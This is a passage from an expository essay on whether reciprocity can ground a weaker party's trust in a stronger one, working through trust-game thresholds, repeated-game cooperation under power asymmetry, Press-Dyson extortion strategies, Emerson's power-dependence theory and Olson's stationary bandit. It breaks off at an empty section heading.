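# Whether reciprocity can ground trust toward a more powerful agent

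## Trust, reciprocity and power: the problem stated

Economists, sociologists and moral philosophers study trust between unequal parties. It concerns anyone who has to decide whether to depend on someone stronger, such as a tenant dealing with a landlord or a small supplier with one large customer. The stronger party could take what the weaker one offers and give nothing back. Reciprocity, the practice of returning benefit for benefit and harm for harm, is one reason to expect that it won't. The problem is whether that reason is good enough to act on, and whether acting on it amounts to trust.

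A few years before the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), supporters of that right set up an organisation known as Jane to connect women who wanted to end a pregnancy with physicians willing to do so illegally. The sociologist Karen Cook retells the case in *Trust in Society*, drawing on a chapter by Carol Heimer. Many of the people who offered such abortions were unqualified, and a woman who was harmed could hardly go to the police, because the operation was itself a crime. The physician also took a risk, since she could reveal who he was, but during the operation she depended on him. Jane could change only what was known about the physicians, so its members questioned each woman afterwards about her physician's competence and trustworthiness, and the organisation could then form its own judgement of the people it used.

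### The one-shot trust game

Economists model the decision to trust as a game with two moves. David Kreps described the game in 1990, and *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) summarises it. The players are A and B, and here A is the weaker party. A moves first and either relies on B or declines. If A declines, the game ends and A keeps its fallback, which is what it gets without cooperation. If A relies on B, B either honours that reliance or exploits it. They play only once, and no court enforces promises.

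Suppose each party has 10 if the weaker one declines to rely on the stronger. If the weaker party relies and the stronger one honours, each gets 15. If the stronger party exploits, it gets 30 and the weaker one gets 0. Backward induction solves the game from its last move. There the stronger party, if it cares only about its own payoff, exploits because 30 is more than 15. The weaker party can foresee this, so it declines because 10 is better than 0, and each ends with 10 instead of the 15 they could have had.

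The stronger party's only advantage here is that it moves last. The problem requires hardly any power and no malice. Kreps's own solution, as James reports it, is to repeat the game often enough that a good reputation is worth keeping.

### How much confidence reliance requires

Backward induction takes the weaker party to be certain of what will happen. Usually it is unsure. Write *s* for its fallback, *h* for its payoff if the stronger party honours, *l* for its payoff if the stronger party exploits, and *p* for the probability that the stronger party honours. Relying brings *ph* + (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and declining brings *s*. Relying is the better choice when *p* is above a threshold:

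*p\** = (*s* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*)

James credits a condition of this form to Snijders and Keren, who stated it in 1999 in utilities rather than money. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet and argued that a person should place it if the odds of winning, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Here the loss is *s* − *l* and the gain is *h* − *s*, so the two conditions are algebraically equivalent.

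One of Coleman's cases shows how demanding the rule can be. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam yard would not release his ship until someone paid for the repairs. The manager arranged the payment without a contract. Hambros stood to lose the £200,000, while its gain, mainly future business from the owner, was harder to calculate. If that business was worth £10,000 (an invented figure), the manager needed odds of repayment better than 20 to 1.

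The threshold responds to each payoff separately:

| Situation | *s* | *h* | *l* | *p\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Exploitation costs more | 10 | 15 | −30 | 0.89 |
| The fallback is worse | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both changes together | 3 | 15 | −30 | 0.73 |

In the starting case, the weaker party should rely on the stronger one only if it thinks the chance that the stronger one will honour its trust is at least two in three. If exploitation would leave the weaker party 30 in debt, that chance must be nearly nine in ten. This fits the common-sense view that you should be surer of someone who can hurt you more.

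In the third row, the fallback drops from 10 to 3, and a one-in-five chance of fair treatment is now enough to make relying rational. Suppose the weaker party puts that chance at one in four. It expects the stronger party to cheat it, but it should still rely, because relying brings 3.75 on average against a fallback of 3. With a fallback of 10, the same choice would be foolish, even though the stronger party and the evidence about its character are the same. A desperate party can therefore rationally rely on someone it has little reason to think trustworthy, so an observer cannot tell whether trust was justified from the fact that relying was rational.

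A stronger party that controls the fallback can therefore make reliance rational by making the fallback worse, for example by buying up the alternatives or punishing refusal. When *s* falls to *l*, the threshold is zero, and the weaker party loses nothing by relying on anyone. In the Jane case, the law had removed the better alternatives, and the physicians benefited whether or not they deserved trust.

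People in that position may not distinguish the two. *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a "blind" truster who may have no other options and can later present the move as a decision to trust. Stanford News (2015) reported research that points the same way. In an investment game, players with less power entrusted more money to their partners than players with more power did. A worse fallback might explain that, if the weaker players had one. But in a separate study of negotiations, the weaker side also thought its partners more trustworthy, which a worse fallback can't explain, because needing someone is no evidence about how they will behave. Need seems to influence the estimate of *p*.

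### What the threshold leaves out

Two of the formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Krueger and colleagues stress that trusters often have only a rough idea of *p*, the chance of fair treatment. They also find that trusters attend closely to their own possible gains and losses but neglect the other side's payoffs, even though the other side's temptation is some of the best evidence about *p*. The payoffs are hard to estimate too. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, whose work Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes, developed the idea of betrayal aversion, which is that people care how an outcome came about as well as what it is. If a loss hurts more when a person inflicts it than when chance does, then *l* is lower than its monetary value, and the threshold is higher.

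James objects instead that in the simple game a party that does not trust can only walk away, whereas in practice it may monitor the other party, insure itself or go to court. In his own model, the alternative to trust is to pay for checking. If a party can afford to check, it has a better alternative to trust, which raises the threshold for trusting. Weaker parties often can't check. A patient, for instance, may be unable to judge a surgeon's work even afterwards.

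People do not generally decide by the threshold, either. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which a participant could keep $5 or hand it to a stranger. If the participant handed it over, the stranger received $20 and could return $10 or keep everything. For someone indifferent to risk, the threshold is 0.5. Participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, and they said they would want a 62% and 75% chance, respectively, before staking $5 on a lottery with the same prize. By their own figures, only about 30% should have handed the money over, but 64% and 56% did, and 79% and 90% of partners chose to give money back.

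So the one-shot game's predictions about the first and second moves both fail. Dunning and colleagues say people trust more than predicted because they feel bound by a norm not to insult a stranger's character by refusing. Krueger and colleagues doubt that there is a general duty to trust, since others do not punish those who decline. On either view, the threshold can still be used to judge whether reliance is wise, even if it describes behaviour poorly. But these were strangers with five dollars at stake, and the partner could keep the money but had no other power over the participant. The result is therefore weak support for relying on someone who has a great deal of power.

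### Reliance, trust and encapsulated interest

The argument so far depends on distinguishing reliance, trust and trustworthiness, which ordinary speech blurs. Reliance is acting in a way that benefits you only if the other party does its part. Trust is reliance plus a favourable expectation about the other party's motives or interests. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Cook, following the political theorist Russell Hardin, adds that trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X, so a person may trust a neighbour with the cat but not with the car.

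Accounts differ on what the favourable expectation has to be about. Hardin's own account, which he calls encapsulated interest, bears most directly on reciprocity. In the version in *Internet Capital* (Hardin 2004), two people have an ongoing relationship in which they do things for each other. I trust you if I am quite sure that you value the relationship enough to want it to continue, because you then have a reason of your own to take my interests into account. Your interests encapsulate mine in the sense that they include them. This gives you a strong interest in not letting me down, though Hardin does not claim that you never will. Cook notes that affection can also lead one person to encapsulate another's interests, as when a mother counts her child's welfare as part of her own.

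Hardin accepts that some trust has another basis, such as a belief that the other person is morally committed to keeping agreements or is reliable by character, but he thinks these cases are much rarer. Other writers, including the philosopher Annette Baier, treat goodwill as central to trust. The choice between these accounts matters a good deal when power is unequal. On Hardin's account, a weaker party can trust a stronger one only if the stronger one wants the relationship to continue, and a stronger party with many other partners may not much care whether it does.

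Force can also make us certain of what someone will do, but Hardin denies that this is trust. If a person does my bidding at gunpoint, there is hardly any risk that they will default, and it is pointless to speak of trusting them. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, uses the same case to argue that power over someone is different from trust in them, even where power affects how much trust there is. In this example, though, the gunman is the one who needs no trust, and the person being threatened has no such assurance about what the gunman will do. A weaker party that wants security has to find another source of leverage or accept the risk.

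Leverage is useful even though it is not trust. In *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that much cooperation comes from arrangements the two sides build because each expects to gain, whatever the general level of trust around them. Such arrangements can make it sensible to rely on a stronger party, which for many purposes is all the weaker party wants.

### Kinds of reciprocity and kinds of power

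"The stronger party will reciprocate" can mean three different things. Reciprocity may be a strategy, where the stronger party returns good for good only as long as it expects to gain by it. It may be a preference, where the stronger party likes repaying kindness, or feels bad when it doesn't, and will give something up to do it. James models this kind of discomfort as a number, *H*, which represents how bad agents feel about falling short of what they promised and is larger for more honest agents. Above a certain *H*, the agent does the work even when nobody is watching. Or reciprocity may be a principle, where the stronger party believes it owes a return and won't trade that obligation for other benefits.

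In *Trust and Reciprocity*, a survey of the economic literature, Charness and Shmidov (2014) distinguish reciprocity from altruism and from a dislike of unequal outcomes, which observers often mistake for reciprocity. A useful test is whether the stronger party would have given the same amount if the weaker party had done nothing for it. If so, the stronger party was not reciprocating, and the weaker party's conduct did not affect the amount.

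Forms of power also need to be distinguished, because they affect the threshold differently. The power to benefit raises *h*. If the stronger party in the starting case could offer 30 instead of 15, the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. The power to harm lowers *l*, which raises the threshold. But if the stronger party can also punish refusal, that power lowers *s* as well, which brings the threshold back down.

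The power to take is the ability to keep what the weaker party hands over, and the power to do without is the ability to lose the weaker party with little consequence. Both chiefly affect *p*. James cites experimental evidence from Snijders and Keren that people are less likely to honour trust when they gain more by exploiting it. On the power to do without, the researchers behind the Stanford findings set out the standard reasoning in Time that powerful people can betray others without suffering much for it because they can always find new people to work with.

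One party need not hold all four. The Amsterdam yard could cost the shipowner at least £20,000 by keeping his ship over a weekend, but a shipyard still needs shipowners. A rich patron may be able to give a great deal but unable to take anything. So we can't tell much about whether it is wise to rely on an agent just from knowing that it is more powerful.

In the starting case, the stronger party moves last and gains 15 by exploiting instead of honouring. The weaker party has already acted and cannot take its reliance back. For *p* to be high, something has to outweigh that 15 or keep the stronger party from weighing it at all. This could be the loss of future dealings, its reputation with others, a commitment it can no longer escape, a wish to repay, or a rule it will not break. The problem is whether any of these would work on a party that may be able to take a great deal and do without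 the weaker party afterwards.

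## Repeated dealings: when returning good for good pays the stronger party

In the one-shot game, the stronger party exploits the weaker one because it faces no consequences. Suppose instead that the two meet repeatedly, and that the weaker party relies on the stronger one until the stronger one cheats, then never again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Cheating then ends a relationship that also benefits the stronger party. If the future benefits outweigh the gain from cheating, the stronger party will return good for good out of self-interest.

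### How much patience cooperation requires

Let *G* be the stronger party's payoff in a round when it grabs what the weaker party offers, *g* its payoff in a round of cooperation, and *d* its fallback payoff in each round after cooperation has ended. The discount factor δ is how much the next round counts relative to this one. It can reflect patience, the probability that there will be a next round, or both.

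A stronger party that always cooperates receives *g* in every round, which is worth *g*/(1 − δ) in total. One that grabs now receives *G* once and *d* ever after, which is worth *G* + δ*d*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

*g*/(1 − δ) ≥ *G* + δ*d*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*G* − *g*) / (*G* − *d*)

In the starting case of the one-shot game, *G* = 30, *g* = 15 and *d* = 10, so the threshold is 15/20, or 0.75. If δ is the chance of another round, a relationship at that threshold lasts four rounds on average. The relationship must also have no fixed end, because if both sides know which round is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation in that round and then in every round before it.

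The stronger party's fallback matters a great deal. With *G* = 10 and *g* = 6, the threshold changes as follows:

| Stronger party's fallback *d* | Threshold for δ | Average number of rounds at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | no finite number |

When *d* = 6, the stronger party does as well without the weaker one as with it, and the condition is met only if δ = 1, which is impossible in a relationship that might end. When *d* is above 6, the stronger party does better alone, so cooperating is not in its interest however patient it is.

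The power to take works differently, because it raises *G*. With *d* = 0, the threshold is 0.4 when grabbing brings 10, 0.7 when it brings 20 and 0.94 when it brings 100. It stays below 1 as long as the stronger party gains anything from the relationship, so a very patient party could resist a very large temptation. If the stronger party gains nothing from the relationship, it has no reason of this kind to cooperate, however patient it is.

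The formula holds only if the weaker party stays away permanently after a betrayal. A weaker party that needs the income may return after missing one round. The stronger party then loses *g* − *d* only once, and it cooperates only if δ ≥ (*G* − *g*)/(*g* − *d*). With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.67 instead of 0.4 when *d* = 0, and it reaches 1 when *d* = 2. The stronger party's fallback can also include what it takes by force. A landlord who could seize 7 a round from a tenant who refused to deal would have a fallback of 7, which is more than the 6 that cooperation brings.

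### When the weaker party has little to give

A weaker party can also lose its leverage over the stronger one because its own contribution is small. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Both do better if both pay than if neither does, but each does better still by keeping *c* and accepting the other's gift. In the paper's unequal version, a high-power player can give (1 + α)*b* and a low-power player only (1 − α)*b*, where α, from 0 to 1, measures the power asymmetry. Both pay the same cost, and the two gifts add up to 2*b*. After each round, another follows with probability *w*, which has the same role as δ.

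Players follow one of two strategies. Those who use tit-for-tat cooperate in the first round and afterwards copy whatever the partner did last. The others always defect. The more successful strategy becomes more common over time, as it would if people copied those who do well. Once every player in both groups uses tit-for-tat, defectors cannot spread if

*w* > *c* / ((1 − α)*b*)

This is the earlier threshold written with different symbols. The stronger party gets *G* = (1 − α)*b* by grabbing once, *g* = (1 − α)*b* − *c* from a round of cooperation, and *d* = 0 afterwards. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 between equals and 0.8 at α = 0.5, where each round of cooperation leaves the stronger party 0.1 better off and the weaker party 1.1 better off. At α = 0.6 the weaker party's gift only just covers the stronger party's cost, and cooperation is impossible from that point on.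 The weaker party's threshold falls as α rises, reaching 0.27 at α = 0.5, so the stronger party always breaks off first.

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't bring it about, because universal defection is stable at every level of asymmetry. At *w* = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the equations imply that a high-power player benefits from tit-for-tat only if more than 44% of the low-power players also reciprocate, compared with about 7% between equals.

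The stronger party's ability to give, (1 + α)*b*, does not appear in the condition. Cooperation fails because the weaker party gives less, which in this model happens whenever the stronger one gives more, since the total is constant. A stronger party that could give ten times as much to a partner who still gave *b* would face the old threshold of *c*/*b*. The model also assumes that both parties have the same cost of cooperating, though helping is often easier for someone with ample means. If the stronger party's cost were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the threshold at α = 0.5 would be 0.2, lower than the original one between equals. So the result is a problem mainly for a weaker party that has little to offer a partner whose cost of cooperating is high.

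Colnaghi and colleagues then let power vary, so that a player may be the stronger party in one relationship and the weaker in the next. Each player can choose separately whether to reciprocate with equals, with stronger partners and with weaker ones, which makes eight strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the winners almost never reciprocate with stronger partners while exploiting weaker ones. Two strategies that depend on power are stable in theory, but in finite populations they hardly ever do better than strategies that ignore it. Players who defect against everybody take over when relationships are short, and players who reciprocate with everybody take over when relationships are long.

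The snowdrift game gives a different result. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, which either can clear alone or both can clear by sharing the work. Each would most like the other to do it, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. When power is permanent, full cooperation has the same threshold as before. When power varies, a strategy of reciprocating with equals and stronger partners while defecting against weaker ones can be stable, and at low to intermediate values of *w* it beats both universal reciprocity and universal defection. Under this strategy, the weaker driver does the digging and gets the same service back on another day, when it is the stronger one. Because that return depends entirely on the positions changing, a party that is always the weaker one never gets it, though it may still dig because a clear road is worth the effort.

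In both games, average cooperation falls as asymmetry grows, and it falls most where *w* is high. The models include only two basic strategies and no mistakes, and they treat power only as the ability to confer larger benefits. Other kinds of power can have different effects. Colnaghi and colleagues note that unequal power to punish has promoted cooperation in some experiments and not in others. The power to punish gives the stronger party a way to deter the weaker one from cheating, but it does not reduce the stronger party's own temptation to cheat.

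These models also have both players move at the same time, whereas a weaker party that must rely on someone usually moves first. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) examines players of equal power who take turns while using a resource that improves when they cooperate and deteriorates when they defect. Taking turns generally makes cooperation harder, partly because a player who defects at the right moment can leave more of the damage to the other. But if a good state of the resource is worth more than a poor one by at least what a player gives up by cooperating, then in the case the paper examines most closely, any strategy that keeps up mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even one that never retaliates. This matters for a weaker party that cannot retaliate, because a stronger party whose cheating would ruin a resource it depends on has a reason not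 to cheat, whatever the weaker party does.

### When one party has more resources

Power may lie in wealth rather than in the size of a favour. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues study a public goods game in which each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The contributor's productivity determines the factor by which each contribution grows, and the players share the pool equally. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium if and only if Grim is one, so the formula applies directly.

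Suppose a rich player starts with 75 and a poor one with 25, and every contribution grows by a factor of 1.6 and is split equally. If both put in everything, each takes out 80, which is 55 more than the poor player started with but only 5 more than the rich one did. If the rich player keeps its 75 while the poor one contributes everything, the rich player ends the round with 95. So for the rich player *G* = 95, *g* = 80 and *d* = 75, and the threshold is 0.75. It would have been 0.25 if each had started with 50. The rich player has little to fear from the end of cooperation because it can fall back on its own 75.

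Productivity can reverse this. For the five arrangements that Hauser and colleagues tested, their condition gives these thresholds:

| Arrangement | Endowments | Productivity factors | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
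| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | none below 1 |

When the richer player is also the more productive one, the threshold is slightly lower than under full equality. The richer player gets back 0.95 of every unit it contributes, so it loses only 0.05 by cooperating. The threshold is lowest, at 0.17, when the more productive player holds about 69% of the wealth. When the richer player is the less productive one, full cooperation leaves it with 72.5, less than the 75 it already had, so it has no reason to take part. Hauser and colleagues also find that extreme inequality always prevents cooperation, however productive the rich player is.

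Their online experiment supported this. Pairs generated the largest surplus when the richer player was more productive, and cooperation quickly broke down when the richer player was less productive. In those pairs, the rich player often contributed the same amount as the poor one rather than the same share of its endowment. The formula suggests why that might last. If each contributes 25, the rich player ends the round with 90 and the poor one with 40, and the threshold for the rich player drops to 0.37. Both gain 15, although the poor player has contributed everything it had and the rich player only a third.

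Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, reproduced the advantage of giving the more productive player a larger endowment, but found that it disappears when the public good is all or nothing, like a dam that is useless until it is finished. Reciprocity matters much less in these games, because a player who contributes more may prompt the other to contribute less. Rich and poor players may also disagree about what is fair, since the rich player tends to favour contributing equal amounts and the poor one equal proportions. Unequal endowments reduced the total payoff in these games, whichever player was more productive.

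### What the folk theorem allows

A stronger party may therefore have good reason to keep cooperating, but how much it will give in return remains open. The main result here is the folk theorem, which Wang and colleagues use to work out their equilibria. If the players in an indefinitely repeated game are patient enough, they can sustain any division of average payoffs that the game makes possible, provided each gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. These equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that nobody would gain by departing from them even after someone else had already done so.

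The standard prisoner's dilemma shows how much room this leaves. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Either player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Suppose the weaker party cooperates in every round and the stronger one in only two rounds out of five. On average, the stronger party gets 4.2 and the weaker one 1.2. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on and get 1 each. Both are patient, so neither departs. The stronger party is perfectly reliable, and the weaker one is right to go along because 1.2 is more than 1, but the arrangement is still grossly unfair.

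Power matters here because it affects the minimum payoff each side can guarantee itself. If the stronger party can push the weaker one's payoff below 1, by punishing it or blocking its exit, even worse arrangements become stable. A weaker party that can leave has a higher minimum.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect anything better. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of equal players who started with random strategies and kept any small change that raised their own payoff. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the overwhelming majority in mutual defection. Most pairs ended up cooperating when one player instead aimed for a high total payoff while the two were doing about equally well, and for a smaller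 gap when they were not. That player began to cooperate on condition that the other did, which eventually made cooperating the other's most profitable reply. A weaker party may be able to do the same with a purely self-interested partner, provided that the partner values its cooperation enough to cooperate rather than lose it.

### Extortion by a predictable partner

The arrangement at 4.2 to 1.2 looks as though it needs the weaker party's agreement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose such terms alone. Their extortioner looks only at the last round and then cooperates with a fixed probability. In one of their examples, with the same payoffs as above, the probabilities are these:

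| Last round | Points (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 |

However the partner plays, the extortioner's average points above 1 will be exactly three times the partner's. In a long game, the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates settles down, so the round-to-round changes in its cooperation must average out to zero. Press and Dyson set each change in proportion to the extortioner's points above 1 minus three times the partner's points above 1, so that difference must also average out to zero.

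The partner can still choose how high both scores will be. Both players get more the more it cooperates, so its best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The multiple, which Press and Dyson call the extortion factor, can be any number from 1 upwards. A factor of 1 is fair, as in tit-for-tat. At a factor of 10, the extortioner earns 4.13 and the partner 1.31. As the factor grows without limit, these scores approach 4.33 and 1, and the partner no longer has any reason to cooperate, so even an extortioner has to leave the partner some of the gain.

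An extortioner does return good for good, but it gives back less than it receives. It is also completely dependable, and a partner with a fallback of 1 is better off relying on it. Self-interest can therefore make reliance rational without making it fair. The two have equal power over each other's payoffs in this example, and the extortioner's advantage comes from fixing its strategy while the partner adapts. Press and Dyson prove that the partner cannot escape by remembering more of the past. It has to refuse to cooperate, which lowers both payoffs, and hope that the extortioner notices and offers better terms. Refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner is no longer watching.

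### How the weaker party can resist

Refusal hurts the extortioner more than it hurts the partner, because of the same rule that makes extortion work. At a factor of 3, the extortioner loses three points for every point the partner gives up. The partner needs to give up only about a quarter of a point, from 1.91 to 1.67, to bring the extortioner down to 3, the score it would have earned by being fair.

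People do seem to resist in this way. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with an extortionate or a generous partner that was actually a computer program. The extortioners outscored every person they played, yet they earned less than the generous partners did, because people would not cooperate fully with them. A new analysis of these data in the published version of *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* finds that full cooperation would have earned participants the most against either kind of partner, but against an extortioner it also produced the greatest inequality. Payoff-seeking alone does not explain what people did. However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, report that extortion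 can also earn more than generosity.

Resistance can also be a fixed policy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe several classes of "unbending" strategies. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) defines these as strategies against which extortion earns less than fairer play, so an extortioner that adjusts its terms to earn as much as possible ends up offering a fair split. Some familiar strategies can even beat an extortioner, such as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. According to *Outlearning extortioners*, this can happen only in games where the two players together get less when just one of them cooperates than when neither does. This isn't true of the standard game, where they get 5 when one cooperates and 2 when neither does.

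Dartmouth's *What Math Can Teach Us About Standing Up to Bullies* (2023) reports Fu's advice for weaker parties, such as suppliers that a large corporation forces to accept low prices by threatening to replace them. He advises them to be unbending, and to withhold cooperation from time to time to deny extortioners the high payoff they want. The advice is sound if the corporation needs this particular supplier. But the corporation's threat is a claim about its fallback, and in the repeated two-player game neither player can be replaced. A supplier that really is replaceable may lose the contract by refusing to bend.

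Studies of how strategies spread reach a similar conclusion. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that the wider family of strategies to which Press and Dyson's extortioners belong gives way over time to less coercive ones, unless its users can recognise each other. Two extortioners who meet gain very little. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise finds that extortion does not last within a single population, although it can help cooperation to get started. When the players come from two separate populations, extortion can take hold in the one that evolves more slowly. The paper's example is a host species that enslaves the organisms living inside it. Landlords and tenants are also two populations, since landlords seldom have to play the tenant's part. If tenants must adapt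 quickly to survive while landlords can wait, the landlords are in the better position to extort.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports a computer tournament of 204 strategies in which the more sophisticated ones could detect extortion and adapt to it. It also notes that extorting weak opponents need not prevent cooperation between strong ones. A stronger party's record of treating its equals fairly is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat anyone weaker.

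Most of this work assumes that the two sides have similar options. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016, *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*) dropped that assumption and found, in both a model and an experiment, that extortion readily emerges when players differ in strategic power. A weaker party's refusal works by lowering the stronger party's payoff, but a stronger party with other options can avoid most of that loss.

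## When the stronger party needs the weaker, or the weaker can leave

A supplier that refuses bad terms gains by it only if its customer would miss it. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a definition of power on this point. A party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other provides and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Emerson's premise is that each party's power equals the other's dependence:

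power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

On this view, power belongs to a relationship, so calling someone powerful means little unless we say over whom. Two people who depend heavily on each other each have a great deal of power over the other, even if neither has an advantage.

Emerson describes two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so learn to take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games, even though A's character has not changed.

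Since each party's dependence has two determinants, there are four ways to reduce an imbalance:

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker party wants less of what the stronger one provides | A child loses interest in playing together | Refusing costs the weaker party less |
| The weaker party finds other sources | Builders who rely on one lender welcome a new one | The weaker party's fallback improves |
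| The stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker one provides | A group gives prestige to a valued member who could easily leave | Cooperation is worth more to the stronger party |
| The stronger party loses its other sources | Workers combine against an employer | The stronger party's fallback gets worse |

The changes in the top two rows make it easier for the weaker party to say no. Those in the bottom two change the stronger party's incentives, so that in the repeated game it needs less patience to keep cooperating. Emerson suggests that prestige is a popular choice because many people value it highly and others lose little by giving it.

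A weaker party sometimes changes its own values instead, until the stronger party's demands hurt less. Emerson calls this cost reduction. The imbalance remains, so the weaker party is as exposed as before to the next demand. Its contentment is then poor evidence that the stronger party treats it well.

### The ruler who expects to stay

Even a stronger party that lives by theft can show restraint when it depends on its victims. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people would prefer a thief who never leaves to one who soon moves on.

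Olson's answer begins with the roving bandit, who takes everything he can carry because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose whatever they make produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit, Olson's term for one strong enough to hold a territory and keep the others out, will be robbing the same people next year. If he takes only part of what they produce, they have a reason to produce more, and his share can exceed everything he could have taken when they produced less. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, note that such a ruler gains by limiting the rate of his theft and providing order and other public goods.

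How much will he take? Suppose that his subjects would produce 100 if he took nothing, and that they produce 1 less for every percentage point he adds to the tax. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the one Olson describes:

| Tax rate | Subjects produce | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
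| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a rate *t* between 0 and 1, the ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is greatest when *t* is one half. He goes no higher because a higher rate would bring him less. His subjects keep 25 each year, and they are right to prefer him to a roving bandit, who would have left them almost nothing.

The subjects still get far less than a fair return. Raising the tax from 30% to 50% brings the ruler 4 more and costs his subjects 24. If keeping the peace costs 5 a year, a tax of about 5.3% would pay for it and leave them nearly 90. Instead, the ruler spends 5 on peace and keeps 20, and his tax halves what they produce. He also underspends on public goods. He gets half of any increase in income, so he will not pay 10 for a bridge that would raise income by 15 and bring him only 7.5.

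The autocrat would take less if he had a larger stake in his subjects' prosperity. Olson compares him with a ruling majority that also earns part of its income in the market, and so loses market income as well as tax revenue when taxes depress production. In the example above, a ruling group that earned a third of all after-tax income would do best with a tax rate of 25%. If it earned half, its best rate would be zero. An absolute ruler whose whole income comes from taxes has no such reason to set a rate below 50%.

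The ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects another twenty years in power will leave the mill alone if he values later income nearly as much as present income. If he expects only five years, he collects 50 by taxing the mill and 100 by seizing it. As his expected reign shortens, the stationary bandit behaves more like a roving one. Subjects therefore have a reason to want their king to live long, and Olson thinks this helps to explain why so many societies wanted dynasties, in which a king has reason to care about the years after his death. But Olson finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

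Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who do not fit. Olson partly anticipates the objection by including military power, prestige and territory among the things autocrats spend their revenue on. This explains why a ruler who already has all the luxury he wants still collects as much tax as he can. It does not explain a ruler with a goal he can achieve just as well by killing or terrifying his subjects, such as removing a class he regards as hostile. Such a ruler may have no reason for restraint even if he expects to rule for decades.

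In Olson's account, each subject works less when they keep less of what they produce, and the ruler loses income. This requires no organisation or threats, but it protects subjects only as long as the ruler needs willing work. Olson observes that hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond subsistence to cover the cost of guarding. Once a captive produces more than that, enslavement can be profitable.

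### Bandits who paid in advance

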